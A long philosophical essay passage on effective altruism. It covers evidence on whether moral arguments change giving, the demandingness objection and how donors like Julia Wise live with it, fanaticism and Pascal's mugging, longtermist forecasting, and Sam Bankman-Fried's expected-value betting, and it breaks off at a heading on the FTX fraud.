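If years of moral reflection reliably changed behaviour, professional ethicists should behave differently from other academics. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other fields in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014) and several related studies. Sixty per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of other philosophers and 45 per cent of professors outside philosophy.

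In Schwitzgebel's figures for 2008, 4 per cent of ethicists reported donating nothing to charity, compared with 10 per cent of other philosophers and 6 per cent of professors in other fields. Among those who gave, ethicists averaged 3.7 per cent of income, other philosophers 2.6 per cent and professors in other fields 3.6 per cent. Ethicists were therefore more generous than other philosophers but hardly more generous than professors outside philosophy.

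The ethicists were not randomly assigned to philosophy, so some may have taken up ethics because they found it hard to be good, and might have behaved worse without it. Many ethicists also reject Singer's view of charity, so giving an ordinary amount need not conflict with their beliefs. Meat is the more telling case, because a majority of ethicists accepted that eating it is wrong, and many of them must have kept eating it. The students in Schwitzgebel's classes, however, changed what they ate for lunch after a single discussion. A moral argument may have most of its effect when it is new, and a professor who has taught it for 20 years may have grown used to accepting it without acting on it.

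Ethicists also lack the public pledge that effective altruists have, and the friends who have taken it too. Philosophy departments judge their members by their arguments, and nobody checks what a colleague gives away. Reflection may mostly change behaviour when a group expects its members to act on their conclusions. That would explain why ethicists and effective altruists differ, but no experiment has tested the idea.

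### From one reading to years of discussion

Average results can hide a few people who change a great deal. "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" strongly influenced one commenter on the *Narrative but not philosophical argument motivates giving* thread, who suspects that philosophical arguments work very well on a small group of people. The experiments could not have found such a group. If an argument led one reader in 100 to give all $10 instead of nothing, without affecting the other 99, the average gift would rise by 10 cents. In the second round of the contest, chance alone would commonly produce a gap of about 20 cents between the control group and the readers of one argument. Researchers would need some 14,000 readers in each group to detect a 10-cent difference reliably.

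Less than 1 per cent of those who understand effective altruism may have taken it up, so even a trial that found no effect would be compatible with everything effective altruists say about how argument changed them. The positive trials are not evidence of such conversions either. Raising the average donation by a dollar that way would require one reader in ten to switch from giving nothing to giving everything, and far fewer people than that become committed effective altruists. The extra money probably came mostly from ordinary people giving a little more than they otherwise would have.

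Most of the donation trials also measured a single decision, made minutes after the reading. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's analysis who teaches Singer's article says it persuaded several of his students to give, but that none of those he followed up with kept giving after the semester ended. Lindauer and colleagues hope the effects of arguments will last longer than those of emotional appeals, because arguments change how people think, but their study did not follow up with participants.

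A member of an effective altruism group who hears a new argument every week may become a little more concerned each time, or she may get used to the arguments, as the professors perhaps did. The small effects of single readings cannot simply be added together. If they could, someone who read the five best contest entries in one afternoon would give away more than half of the $10, but nobody has tested this.

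The contest also tested persuasion in only one direction, whereas reflection involves hearing both sides. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum felt uneasy about it because the same method could find a convincing argument for any action. If Schwitzgebel and Cushman had offered $1,000 for the best case for keeping the money, they might well have found texts that lowered donations. Entries that answered objections drew slightly smaller donations than the others, but with 20 features under comparison, one such small difference is likely to turn up by chance.

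These experiments resemble life among like-minded people even less. Most participants read alone at a screen, and even the students had only one discussion. Members of the movement spend years among friends and colleagues who share their views, which could strengthen the effect of argument or make them care more even without it.

An effective altruism group with more applicants than places on an introductory course could run a better test if it filled the places by lottery, then asked both winners and losers for donation receipts five years later. Because everyone in the comparison would have applied, prior interest could not explain a difference between the two groups. To find out whether the arguments or the new friends had caused it, the organisers would also need to run a version of the course in which people read the same texts but never met.

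## How much the commitment demands, and how people live with it

Someone who accepts Singer's strong principle must keep giving until giving more would hurt them about as much as it would help the recipient. Many philosophers think this counts against the principle. Their argument, known as the demandingness objection, is that no reasonable morality requires so much of anyone.

Thomas Hurka's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, shows how much standard consequentialist views demand. On these views, the right act is always the one with the best outcome, counting everyone's good equally. A person is then wrong to spend an evening watching television if she could have volunteered at a food bank, and wrong to volunteer there if she could have done more good delivering medicine in Africa. If she could save two strangers by dying, she would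 have to die. Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, calls one dimension of the demandingness problem "breadth", meaning that a duty to bring about the best outcome covers small choices as well as large ones.

The commitment can still demand a lot of people who reject consequentialism. W. D. Ross thought killing, lying and breaking promises were wrong in themselves, but he also thought people must do as much good as they can without committing such wrongs.

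Some consequentialists reply that their view requires less than it seems to, because people know their own families' needs better than those of strangers and so do the most good by helping family. This is partly right, but as Hurka says, a well-off man can't seriously doubt that $1,000 would do more for people it saves from starvation than for his own household.

### Where a limit could come from

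In 1982 the philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed that morality should allow for the fact that each of us cares more about our own projects because they are ours. It could let a person count her own good for more than other people's, say up to ten times more. She doesn't have to use this permission, so she may still make a heroic sacrifice.

Under Scheffler's factor of ten, the donor in the earlier example, who earns $60,000, gives a stranger's interests a tenth of the weight of her own, so she keeps only $6,000. A factor of 100 would let her keep everything, but only until she heard of a more effective charity, so a fixed factor does little to limit how much she may have to give.

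Theron Pummer and others would let the permission grow with what a person has already given up. Suppose the donor's factor starts at ten and doubles each time her remaining income halves. She can then stop at about $19,000, still having given more than two-thirds of her income. A fixed limit on lifetime sacrifice would be simpler, but someone who had reached it could refuse to spend even $1 to save a drowning child.

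Liam Murphy objects that a person's duty should not become heavier because other people neglect theirs. He asks each person to do only what she would have to do if everyone did their part, which is the argument Singer rejected when he discussed the £5 gift. How much she must give depends on how many people could share the giving. Making everyone's income equal would cost each donor $29,700 if there were one donor like her for every poor person, and $5,400 if there were ten.

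| Rule | The donor gives | She keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Singer's strong principle | $59,400 | $600 |
| She may count herself 10 times | $54,000 | $6,000 |
| The same, with a factor that grows as she gives | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Fair share, one donor per poor person | $29,700 | $30,300 |
| Giving What We Can pledge | $6,000 | $54,000 |
| Fair share, ten donors per poor person | $5,400 | $54,600 |
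| She may count herself 100 times | $0 | $60,000 |

Murphy's rule has awkward results when few people can help. If two people could save a third by paying $10 each, but one refuses, then on Murphy's view the other has no duty to pay the full $20 and may let the third person die. When only one person can help, her share is the whole rescue, so the rule requires her to carry it out even if it costs her life.

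Cullity argues that a stranger's life is worth saving because, once out of danger, he can spend time and money on friendships and pleasures of his own. If it is wrong for me to spend $1,000 on such things, it is presumably wrong for him too, and surely morality can't require me to help him do wrong. So some spending on oneself must be permissible. Richard Arneson replies that a pleasure is good for the person who has it even if he ought to have given the money away, and that the same $1,000 buys more good in a poor man's life than in mine. I think Arneson is right that the demanding view does not contradict itself. Even if Cullity's argument worked, it would not show how much spending is permissible, because friendship can cost very little.

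In his doctoral thesis, *The Demands of Consequentialism*, Mulgan (1994) examined the theories of Scheffler, Murphy and several others and found that none adequately answered the objection that consequentialism demands too much. Much of the difficulty is that a single factor for the extra weight people may give their own interests has to fit too many cases. A factor low enough to require a rich man to help the poor may also require someone to give up her legs for a handful of strangers.

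### Integrity and moral saints

Bernard Williams thought consequentialism had a deeper problem than how much it demands. He imagined George, a chemist with strong objections to chemical and biological weapons, who can take a job at a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take it and the work will go faster. A consequentialist must tell George to accept. Williams called it absurd to ask a man to set aside the commitments that make him who he is whenever doing so would have better consequences.

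Hurka points out that George believes taking the job would be *wrong*, which is different from believing it would require too great a sacrifice. A morality can also be too demanding without threatening anyone's identity, for instance by forbidding people to relax. For some effective altruists, helping strangers is itself the commitment that makes them who they are, so Williams's argument gives them no reason to hold back. It applies better to an effective altruist who has also wanted all her life to be a mother.

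Susan Wolf's "Moral Saints" (1982) is about whether anyone should want to be as morally good as possible. Her saint makes every action as good as it can be. Since he spends all his time helping the hungry and the sick, he doesn't read Victorian novels, play the oboe or work on his tennis. Wolf found this life unattractive. She concluded that moral goodness is one of several standards for judging a life, and that a person can have good reason not to put it first every time. She did not conclude that morality should be less demanding.

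Someone who shares Wolf's view could accept everything Singer says about duty and still not end up with an overriding commitment. She would agree that she morally ought to give more, but deny that this settles what to do. Singer could reply that the oboe looks less important from the point of view of a child who is going blind. That is true, but Wolf's question was whether one must always decide from the child's point of view.

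### Accepting the demands

Nearly everyone accepts that we have some duty to promote the good. In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Shelly Kagan argued that anyone who claims we may do less than the best must therefore justify that claim. He found that none of the proposed justifications succeeds, and that some merely restate the claim in grander words. Hurka notes that Kagan's starting point is open to dispute, since perhaps a permission needs no more justification than the duty it limits.

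David Sobel questioned whose losses critics count when they object that a morality demands too much. They count a woman's death against a morality that requires her to die for two strangers, but they don't count the strangers' deaths against one that lets her live. Sobel thought this assumed that what we cause matters more than what we allow, which consequentialists deny. The usual reply is that a demand falls on the person who has to meet it, so her losses are the relevant ones. That explains how people use the word "demanding", but it doesn't address what the two strangers lose.

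Singer's own defence rests on the case of a child drowning in a pond, which can support only part of his conclusion. To show that people must give until they are nearly destitute, he would need a case where everyone agrees that the passer-by must lose both her legs to save the child, and few people would agree to that. The pond case may also involve a special duty. Suppose the passer-by is on her way to make an urgent donation that would save two lives. Many people think she should stop for the child, although going on would do more good. If they are right, the duty to rescue someone in front of us is separate from the general duty to do good, and stronger.

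Giving to charity is more like walking past a long row of ponds, each with a drowning child, than walking past just one. Each rescue requires only a small sacrifice, but someone who stopped for every child would spend all day rescuing them. Defenders of the strong principle accept that she must keep going, while most other people think that she may stop at some point.

### People who tried it

Larissa MacFarquhar profiles Julia Wise and Jeff Kaufman in *Strangers Drowning* (2015), and Wise has also written about their life herself. Wise's concern for others was never mild. According to The Politic's *Sharing the Future* (2022), she was so empathetic as a child that her parents worried she would end up destitute, and by high school she already thought of donations as a way to make the world fairer. The couple were giving away a third of their income in 2008, before Giving What We Can existed.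 Since 2012 they have given about half, including $400,000 in one recent year, when Kaufman was an engineer at Google. Their lives are therefore weak evidence on whether argument can create concern, but they illustrate well what happens when someone takes the argument literally.

In *Cheerfully*, Wise (2013) recalls deciding as a young woman that it would be immoral to have children, because they would take money and time from better causes. When her father said this didn't sound like a life that would make her happy, she told him, "My happiness is not the point." She had always wanted to be a parent, and a few years later she was bitter about the decision, which was making her "sick and miserable".

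Kaufman found a way out by changing how they budgeted. At the time, Wise was giving away everything she earned, and they were living on part of his salary. They used books to estimate what it would cost to raise a child, and he set that sum aside from his own earnings. She could spend it on a child, holidays or anything else, but she could not donate it. With donation ruled out, she saw at once that she wanted a child more than anything else she could spend it on, and they now have three.

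The Life You Can Save's *Giving Cheerfully* calls this a "more moderate course", although the couple were still giving away almost half their income. Wise and Kaufman decided that ruling out children "wasn't worth having a breakdown over", though Wise did not claim to have found a flaw in the reasoning against having them. She suspected that she would be more useful to the world if she was content with her own life. She advised others to test their limits and to stop when something made them bitter.

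Bernadette Young, a doctor married to Toby Ord, had long wanted a child but for a time believed that her commitments ruled it out. The couple eventually agreed that they could pay for a child from the money they had not pledged to give away, because their pledge was fixed and they could treat the rest of their income as theirs to spend. While she was pregnant, she read dismissive remarks by other effective altruists about how much work parents would fail to get done.

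Becoming a mother also affected how Wise thought about strangers. She told The Politic that before she had children, she could half persuade herself that a nuclear war might not be so bad, since nobody would be left to be sad about it, but afterward she couldn't. Her love for her children seems to have made a catastrophe for humanity harder to dismiss, though critics of impartiality sometimes say that love for particular people competes with concern for humanity.

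Zell Kravinsky, a property investor in Pennsylvania, had trouble finding any limit to how much he should give. Ian Parker's 2004 profile in *The New Yorker* describes how Kravinsky gave away nearly all of a fortune of about $45 million and then, in 2003, gave a kidney to a stranger. Kravinsky put the risk of dying from the operation at 1 in 4,000. He reasoned that keeping the kidney would mean valuing his life at 4,000 times that of someone who would die without it. His wife objected, partly because one of their own children might need a kidney.

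His figure is too high if the recipient might have survived on dialysis or found another donor. If the kidney raised her chance of living by only a quarter, the ratio would be 1,000, which is still far above anything Scheffler had in mind. If the risk of death were the only drawback, even a rule that let people give their own interests a hundred times the weight of other people's would oblige most healthy adults to give up a kidney, and hardly anyone believes they have that obligation. Fiona Woollard's account fits the common judgement better. She argues that our bodies would not really belong to us if we were morally required to give them up whenever someone else stood to gain more.

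The Daily Herald describes a donor named Ottens who gives to reduce animal suffering. He looked for the most stressful job he could stand, because stressful jobs tended to pay more. He and his wife don't take expensive holidays, and they rule out cutting their donations when they plan the year's finances. His account is fairly cheerful, but working so close to his breaking point leaves him little room for bad luck.

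Others say they have given up nothing. A co-founder of GiveWell, who left a job in finance to start it, wrote on its blog that the move had involved "no sacrifice whatsoever", because he found the new work more interesting and the pay cut hardly affected how he lived.

### Guilt and exhaustion

Most of the evidence on how members feel about these demands comes from what they choose to write. In the comments on Wise's *Cheerfully*, one reader says that the need to be altruistic had become a need to punish themselves for being lucky. Another feels guilty about booking a holiday or buying a drink in a bar, and describes an inner voice that keeps asking how much of their savings they really need. People sometimes call this scrupulosity, a persistent and distressing fear of doing wrong that has long been familiar in religious life.

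A third, more ambivalent reader feels guilty about most of life and deeply indebted to the world, but says these feelings are also a source of identity and strength, and that losing them would be like betraying "something like god". Such a person could hear advice to relax as advice to care less.

Such accounts show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. A commenter on Wise's later essay *You have more than one goal, and that's fine* (2019) argues that the people who write about moral worry are those who experience it, and that others repeat their warnings without having had the experience. He says that if he thinks he shouldn't buy a mocha, he doesn't, and if he buys one anyway, he gets on with his day. Another believes that long-standing members mostly learned years ago not to judge everything by its effect on the world, but that each wave of newcomers has to learn this for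 itself, and that the newcomers make one another anxious in the meantime.

Finding out whether the ideas cause distress would require knowing how anxious people were before they joined. A movement that asks how much good each pound could do will probably attract conscientious people, some of whom would have felt guilty about something else. People who burned out and left are also hard to find, and surveys of members' priorities miss them for the same reason. The Politic spoke to eleven effective altruists and found none who took the moral case against having children very seriously, but anyone the movement had made miserable enough to leave was unlikely to be among the eleven.

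### A tenth, and a budget of one's own

Berg (2023) observes that effective altruists have a clear standard for where to give, namely wherever the money does the most good. They have no comparable standard for how much to give. MacAskill's definition of effective altruism leaves the amount open, and in practice the usual answer is the tenth of income that Giving What We Can asks for. Wise, who was running that organisation at the time, defended the figure as large enough to matter and small enough for someone on a charity salary to afford.

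The arguments give no particular reason to set the norm at 10 per cent of income. The best case for it is that people will give that much. Ben Smith, a neuroscientist in the movement, told The Politic that asking for large sacrifices probably discourages many people who would otherwise take part. Hurka raises the difficulty that a stricter rule might do more good even if people often broke it. A 10 per cent norm kept 80 per cent of the time would raise 8 per cent of people's income, while a 30 per cent norm kept only 30 per cent of the time would raise 9 per cent. Nobody knows how often people would keep the stricter norm.

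The practical case shows that ten per cent is a sensible amount to ask for, but it may not reassure a donor as much as she wants. If the strong principle is true, she still does wrong each time she keeps money that would do more good elsewhere, even if nobody should blame her for it.

Wise's 2019 essay gives a more thorough answer. She has several goals, including improving the world, enjoying time with her children and being a good friend, and she doesn't expect one activity to serve them all. If a friend is raising money for a sick uncle, she gives from the budget that also pays for coffee with friends, and feels no need to argue that this is the best use of the money. Once a year she fixes the size of a separate budget for doing as much good as she can, and she compares charities strictly when deciding how to spend it. She later added that she does want people to put significant resources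 towards improving the world, and worried that the essay might push those who give little in the wrong direction. In *In a discouraging world, you can afford to change things* (Wise, 2025), she recommends giving a set fraction of income as part of an ongoing budget.

One utilitarian reader rejected her claim that she has several goals of equal standing. He saw no reason to care more about her family or a local arts group than about anyone else in the world. He accepted shared standards for how much to give, such as the 10 per cent pledge, as long as they are justified by the good they do. A different reader described the wish to prevent suffering as an infinite goal, so that every hour and every pound spent on anything else needs a reason. This reader came to accept personal spending by thinking of it as compassion towards oneself. On that view, other goals are justified only because they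 serve the infinite one.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks all such limits are evasions. In *Why I am not an effective altruist* (2022), he argues that the movement grew out of utilitarianism, which leads to conclusions almost nobody can accept, and that its leaders keep diluting it with extra rules, such as the rule that effective altruism doesn't require anyone to sacrifice her own interests. He compares these rules to the epicycles that ancient astronomers added to save the theory that the planets circle the Earth. He prefers the diluted version and wants it diluted further, but thinks the need to dilute it shows that something was wrong from the start.

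His charge fits someone who believes the strong principle and adds a limit because its implications frighten her. It doesn't fit someone who had always cared about her friends and children, came across Singer's argument, and concluded that it was right about strangers but that other things matter too. This second person adjusted a principle to fit her judgements about particular cases, as people do in any other part of ethics.

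To tell whether a member allows herself a family only so that she can keep working, we can imagine a pill that prevents burnout and bitterness. If work were her only reason, she should take the pill and give the family up, so a member who refuses has reasons of her own for wanting children. Wise gave both kinds of reason in 2013, when she wrote that she had always wanted to be a parent and that she thought she would be more helpful if she was happy. By 2019 she was writing about time with her children as one of the things she wanted, without mentioning how it helped her work. As far as two short essays can show, her commitment to strangers was still large after further reflection, but it left more room for other things she wanted.

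Reflection had also produced the problem, since an argument first convinced her she should not have children. Misery stopped her, rather than a counterargument, though she then treated it as evidence about what she could live with. Kaufman's condition that she could not donate the money kept her from reopening the question every time she spent something. Fixing the budget once a year has much the same effect. For the rest of the year she can buy a coffee without weighing it against a life, and when the year ends she has to decide again whether she is giving enough.

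## When tiny chances of vast value take over

A commitment to doing the most good can become extreme in a way that has little to do with personal sacrifice. Someone might give up the certainty of doing a large amount of good for a tiny chance of doing vastly more. Philosophers call the view that such choices are justified "fanaticism."

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) defines fanaticism roughly as the view that, for any sure good of value *v* and any probability *p* above zero, however small, there is some finite value *V* so large that a chance *p* of getting *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *v* for certain.

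Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value has to prefer a tiny chance of a good outcome to a certain benefit if the outcome is valuable enough. A chance *p* of gaining value *V* is worth *p* × *V*, which is more than a certain value *v* whenever *V* is greater than *v*/*p*. Suppose a donor can either save one child from malaria or buy one chance in 10²⁰ of securing humanity's whole future. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, that chance is worth 10,000 lives, so she has to buy it, even though the child will die and the gamble will almost certainly fail.

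In everyday use, "fanatic" describes a person, not a view about gambles. According to *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*, Locke, Hume, Shaftesbury and Kant had in mind someone with an unwavering commitment to an ideal, who refuses to let reason test it and claims some authority for it beyond reason. "Zealotry" is a better word for that attitude. A philosopher can accept the view about gambles without being a zealot, hesitantly and after reading every objection to it, and a zealot may never have calculated an expected value.

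### A mugger without a gun

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, invented the best-known example, and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger stops Blaise Pascal in an alley, finds that he has forgotten his gun, and proposes a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which contains 10 livres, the mugger will bring him a much larger sum the next day. Pascal thinks there may be 1 chance in 1,000 that he would see 100 livres. When the mugger raises the offer to 20,000, Pascal answers that this is far less likely, since the man probably doesn't have that much money.

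This reply is sensible, because if the chance of payment falls at least as fast as the promise grows, a bigger promise is never more attractive. So the mugger claims to have magical powers that would let him keep any finite promise. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will use them as promised at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which come to 100 days in expectation. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and gives him the wallet.

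Pascal could have replied that another stranger might reward him just as richly for keeping his wallet. If the two possibilities were equally likely, they would cancel out. But the mugger's word is some evidence, however poor, and with so many days of life at stake, a very slight difference in probability is enough to favor handing it over. In a sequel, *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility, and the two discuss how far this would protect him from future muggings.

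In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. Balfour has this mugger rely on plausible facts about the long-term future, and on the realistic though infinitesimal chance that an everyday act will affect it, because a longtermist may feel that she can ignore a story about magic.

### The devil's tickets

Most people think Pascal should keep his wallet, but it is hard to find a consistent rule that lets him. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for 100 years at 0.998, then for 1,000 years at 0.997. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and makes it only 0.1 per cent less likely. The man makes 50,000 swaps and dies that night,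 holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

Each swap looks like a good deal, but nobody would want to make them all. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles has one of three unwelcome features. On a *reckless* theory, every swap in the series is worth making, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. On a *timid* theory, at least one swap is not worth making, and no prize, however large, could make up for its slight loss of probability. A theory that is neither violates transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

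The proof uses a series of swaps. If a theory is not timid, there is always a larger prize that makes a slightly lower chance of winning worth accepting, and enough of these swaps will bring the probability as close to zero as anyone likes. By transitivity, the long shot at the end is better than the sure prize at the start. Someone who gives up transitivity can approve of every swap and still prefer the sure prize to the long shot. But she might then pay a little for each swap, pay again to get the sure prize back, and end up with the same prize she started with and less money.

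Wilkinson defends fanaticism, although he shares the intuition against it. He distrusts that intuition because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. These mistakes are a good reason to take 1 per cent risks more seriously, but a much weaker reason to let a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance decide anything.

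The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that maximising expected value pays off in the long run, but we live only once. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and if they all maximise expected value, even very unlikely gambles will eventually pay off. That is plausible for chances of one in a million, but chances of one in 10¹⁰⁰ would require more gamblers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Wilkinson does, however, think the universe plausibly contains infinitely many gamblers. The reply also requires the gambles to be independent, whereas bets on humanity's survival all depend on what happens to the same planet.

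### What the escapes cost

The most natural way to avoid fanaticism is to cap value. Suppose that *N* good lives are together worth *N*/(*N* + 1,000,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance is then never worth more than a quadrillionth, whatever the mugger promises.

With a ceiling, however, the right choice can depend on people nobody can affect. For example, someone might have to choose between adding a million good lives for certain and taking a 1 per cent chance of adding a billion. If nobody else has ever lived, the certain million is worth 0.5 and the gamble about 0.01. If a trillion good lives already exist elsewhere, both options add almost nothing, but the gamble adds ten times as much. Wilkinson, updating an objection of Derek Parfit's, points out that a choice between two charities could depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and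 Thomas find it implausible that rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty could become trivial because of wonderful events long ago in remote galaxies. They think a limit on badness is even harder to believe, since another year of misery doesn't seem to matter less when there have already been many others.

They also argue against timid theories in general. A timid theory might imply that a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people is at least as good as a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any larger number. Suppose the 10 per cent chance comes from a raffle whose winning ticket sets off a machine that saves 1,000 people. The machine is then changed to save 10,000 people in 99 cases out of 100, and 999 in the other case, which is surely better. A second change makes it save 100,000 people or, in the same rare case, 998. After 1,000 such changes, it saves nobody in the rare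 case, and the raffle offers a 9.9 per cent chance of saving an almost unimaginable number of people. Every change was an obvious improvement, but the timid theory implies that the final raffle is no better than the original.

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. But almost anything is improbable when described in enough detail. Ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability, so a person who ignored every one would see no value in an even chance of living those ten years.

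Beckstead and Thomas repair the proposal by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. Somebody still has to choose the cut-off, and small risks add up. A person who ignores 1 in 10,000 risks of death and takes 10,000 of them has a 63 per cent chance of dying.

Ordinary caution does not prevent fanaticism. A cautious woman might count every doubling of the number of lives saved as equally valuable, so that going from one life to two matters as much to her as going from a million to two million. She would still give up a sure doubling for a one-in-a-million chance of slightly more than a million doublings. The prize has to be far larger than it would for a less cautious person, but some prize is always large enough. Some prize is also always large enough under Lara Buchak's theory, which gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble.

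Accepting recklessness instead also causes problems. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. She saves two people if that happens on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds one life to the expected total, which is therefore infinite. If she maximises expected value, she would let any finite number of people die to play. However, the game is certain to save only a finite number, so she would then let all of them die to play again.

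Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories run into problems of this kind even if we don't assume expected value theory. A reckless agent must also prefer the tiniest chance of an infinite good to any finite good, which makes her vulnerable to Pascal's original wager about heaven. They argue that even someone who gives recklessness some credence will end up reckless if she handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility across theories.

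Schwitzgebel draws a different lesson from their paradox. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), he argues that people did without formal decision theory for almost all of history, and that it is not irrational to set it aside when it leads to bad results, as it does when values are huge. This would let Pascal keep his wallet. It would also leave longtermists without the tool where they most want to use it, and it gives no rule for telling when a value is too large.

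### How far we can predict

Longtermists might avoid this problem if ordinary probabilities were enough to support their case. Or we may be able to predict so little about the far future that tiny probabilities of affecting it do not add up to much. Tarsney tests both ideas in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* by comparing two ways of spending $1 million. The first is public health in poor countries, where the money buys 10,000 years of healthy life. The second is preventing an existential catastrophe.

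To estimate what that would achieve, Tarsney assumes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for that whole time. A million dollars would pay for about two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance of survival by 2 in 100 trillion. He thinks the assumption is far too pessimistic, and chose it to make the case for longtermism harder to establish.

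The benefit also may not last, because a later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the money saved. And the money may have made less difference than it seemed to, because if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place. Tarsney calculates how rare such events would have to be for preventing catastrophe to do more good than spending on public health.

| Assumptions | Yearly chance of such an event must be below |
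|---|---|
| Humans eventually settle other stars | about 1 in 7,400 |
| Humans never leave the solar system | about 1 in 83 million |
| They never leave, but $1 million reduces the risk 5,000 times as much and the future is 100 times as valuable | about 1 in 170 |

The limit of 1 in 83 million is very hard to meet, since the yearly chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth may be higher. So on pessimistic assumptions, our inability to predict the future looks like a good reason to choose public health.

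But nobody can be sure of the pessimistic assumptions. Tarsney suggests at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that humans will settle the stars. If they do, he suggests at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that such events happen no more than once in a million years on average, and a 1 in a million chance that an average star powers 10²⁵ simulated lives at a time. The chance of all three is then at least one in a trillion, which is enough to make preventing catastrophe more than 100 billion times as good as public health.

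Even with limited foresight, someone who maximises expected value will therefore still be swayed by tiny chances of vast value, unless she is extraordinarily confident that the future will be small or short. An anonymous reviewer told Tarsney that the chance that his more optimistic assumptions are true might be as low as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident, though he admits that the evidence doesn't settle it.

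He also suggests measuring how far a choice depends on long shots by cutting the same share off the best and worst ends of each option's possible outcomes, and increasing that share until a different option comes out on top. A choice that changes after cutting a billionth depends almost entirely on extremes, while one that changes only after cutting a quarter would look sensible even to someone who dislikes long shots.

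### Which priorities need long shots

Many effective altruists put AI risk first because they think the danger is large and near. Someone who believes that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within 30 years doesn't need a special theory to be worried, just as she wouldn't need one if her plane had a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

Her own donation still has only a tiny chance of making the difference. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* compares this with voting. Suppose a voter has one chance in 10 million of deciding an election, and the better result would be worth $1,000 to each of 100 million people. Her vote is worth $10,000 in expectation, and hardly anyone would call casting it a case of Pascal's mugging.

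This is a good answer to someone who objects only that the probability is small. But past elections show how often the vote is close, while no similar record shows how much safety research reduces the risk from AI. Some attempts to reduce it may have backfired. The *Economist* leader reprinted in the Hindustan Times argues that the laboratories effective altruists helped start have probably sped up AI development by adding to the competition.

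Other priorities do depend on tiny chances of vast value. Searching for the remaining large asteroids beats bednets only if the future population is enormous. One of Wilkinson's examples, research into running minds on a form of matter that will be common in the universe's distant future, depends on such chances entirely. Pascal's mugger is a problem for a donor who gives to an AI charity because they think a disaster very unlikely but the future too vast to ignore, but not for one who gives the same sum to the same charity because they expect a disaster in the 2030s.

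### Betting the world

Sam Bankman-Fried accepted a gamble that philosophers usually present as an objection. According to 80,000 Hours, he was the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects before FTX collapsed. He called himself a utilitarian as a student, before MacAskill suggested that he earn to give. So his life is better evidence of where such a commitment can lead than of how mild concern becomes overriding.

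On 6 January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). Cowen asked whether a follower of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then asked whether he would play a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing it, double or nothing.

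Bankman-Fried first checked that the two Earths would not interact, since people from one might have colonised the other anyway. He was then willing to keep playing. Cowen asked whether this wouldn't lead him into non-existence. Bankman-Fried replied that it wouldn't necessarily, because it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

| Bets | Value if the world survives (start = 1) | Chance that it survives | Expected value |
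|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 2 | 4 | 26% | 1.04 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 50 | about 1.1 quadrillion | about 1 in 420 trillion | 2.69 |

After ten bets, the expected value is 1.22 times its starting value, but there is a 99.88 per cent chance that nothing is left. As with the devil's tickets, every bet raises the expected value, so someone who maximises it never has a reason to stop, and if she keeps betting forever she is certain to destroy everything.

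Bankman-Fried took a similar view of money. In December 2020 he wrote on Twitter about the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much to bet if you want your money to grow as fast as possible in the long run. He imagined having $100,000 and a 10 per cent chance of winning 10,000 times his stake. The formula gives a stake of about $10,000, but he wrote that he would bet more like $50,000, because for him the value of money rose almost in proportion to the amount.

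This makes sense for a small donor. A second million changes a rich man's life much less than the first did, but malaria charities can use the second almost as well as the first. Bankman-Fried, however, was supplying so much of the money for some causes that losing it would do them more harm than doubling it would do them good, so even a perfectly impartial person in his position had reason to be careful.

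### What drove the fraud

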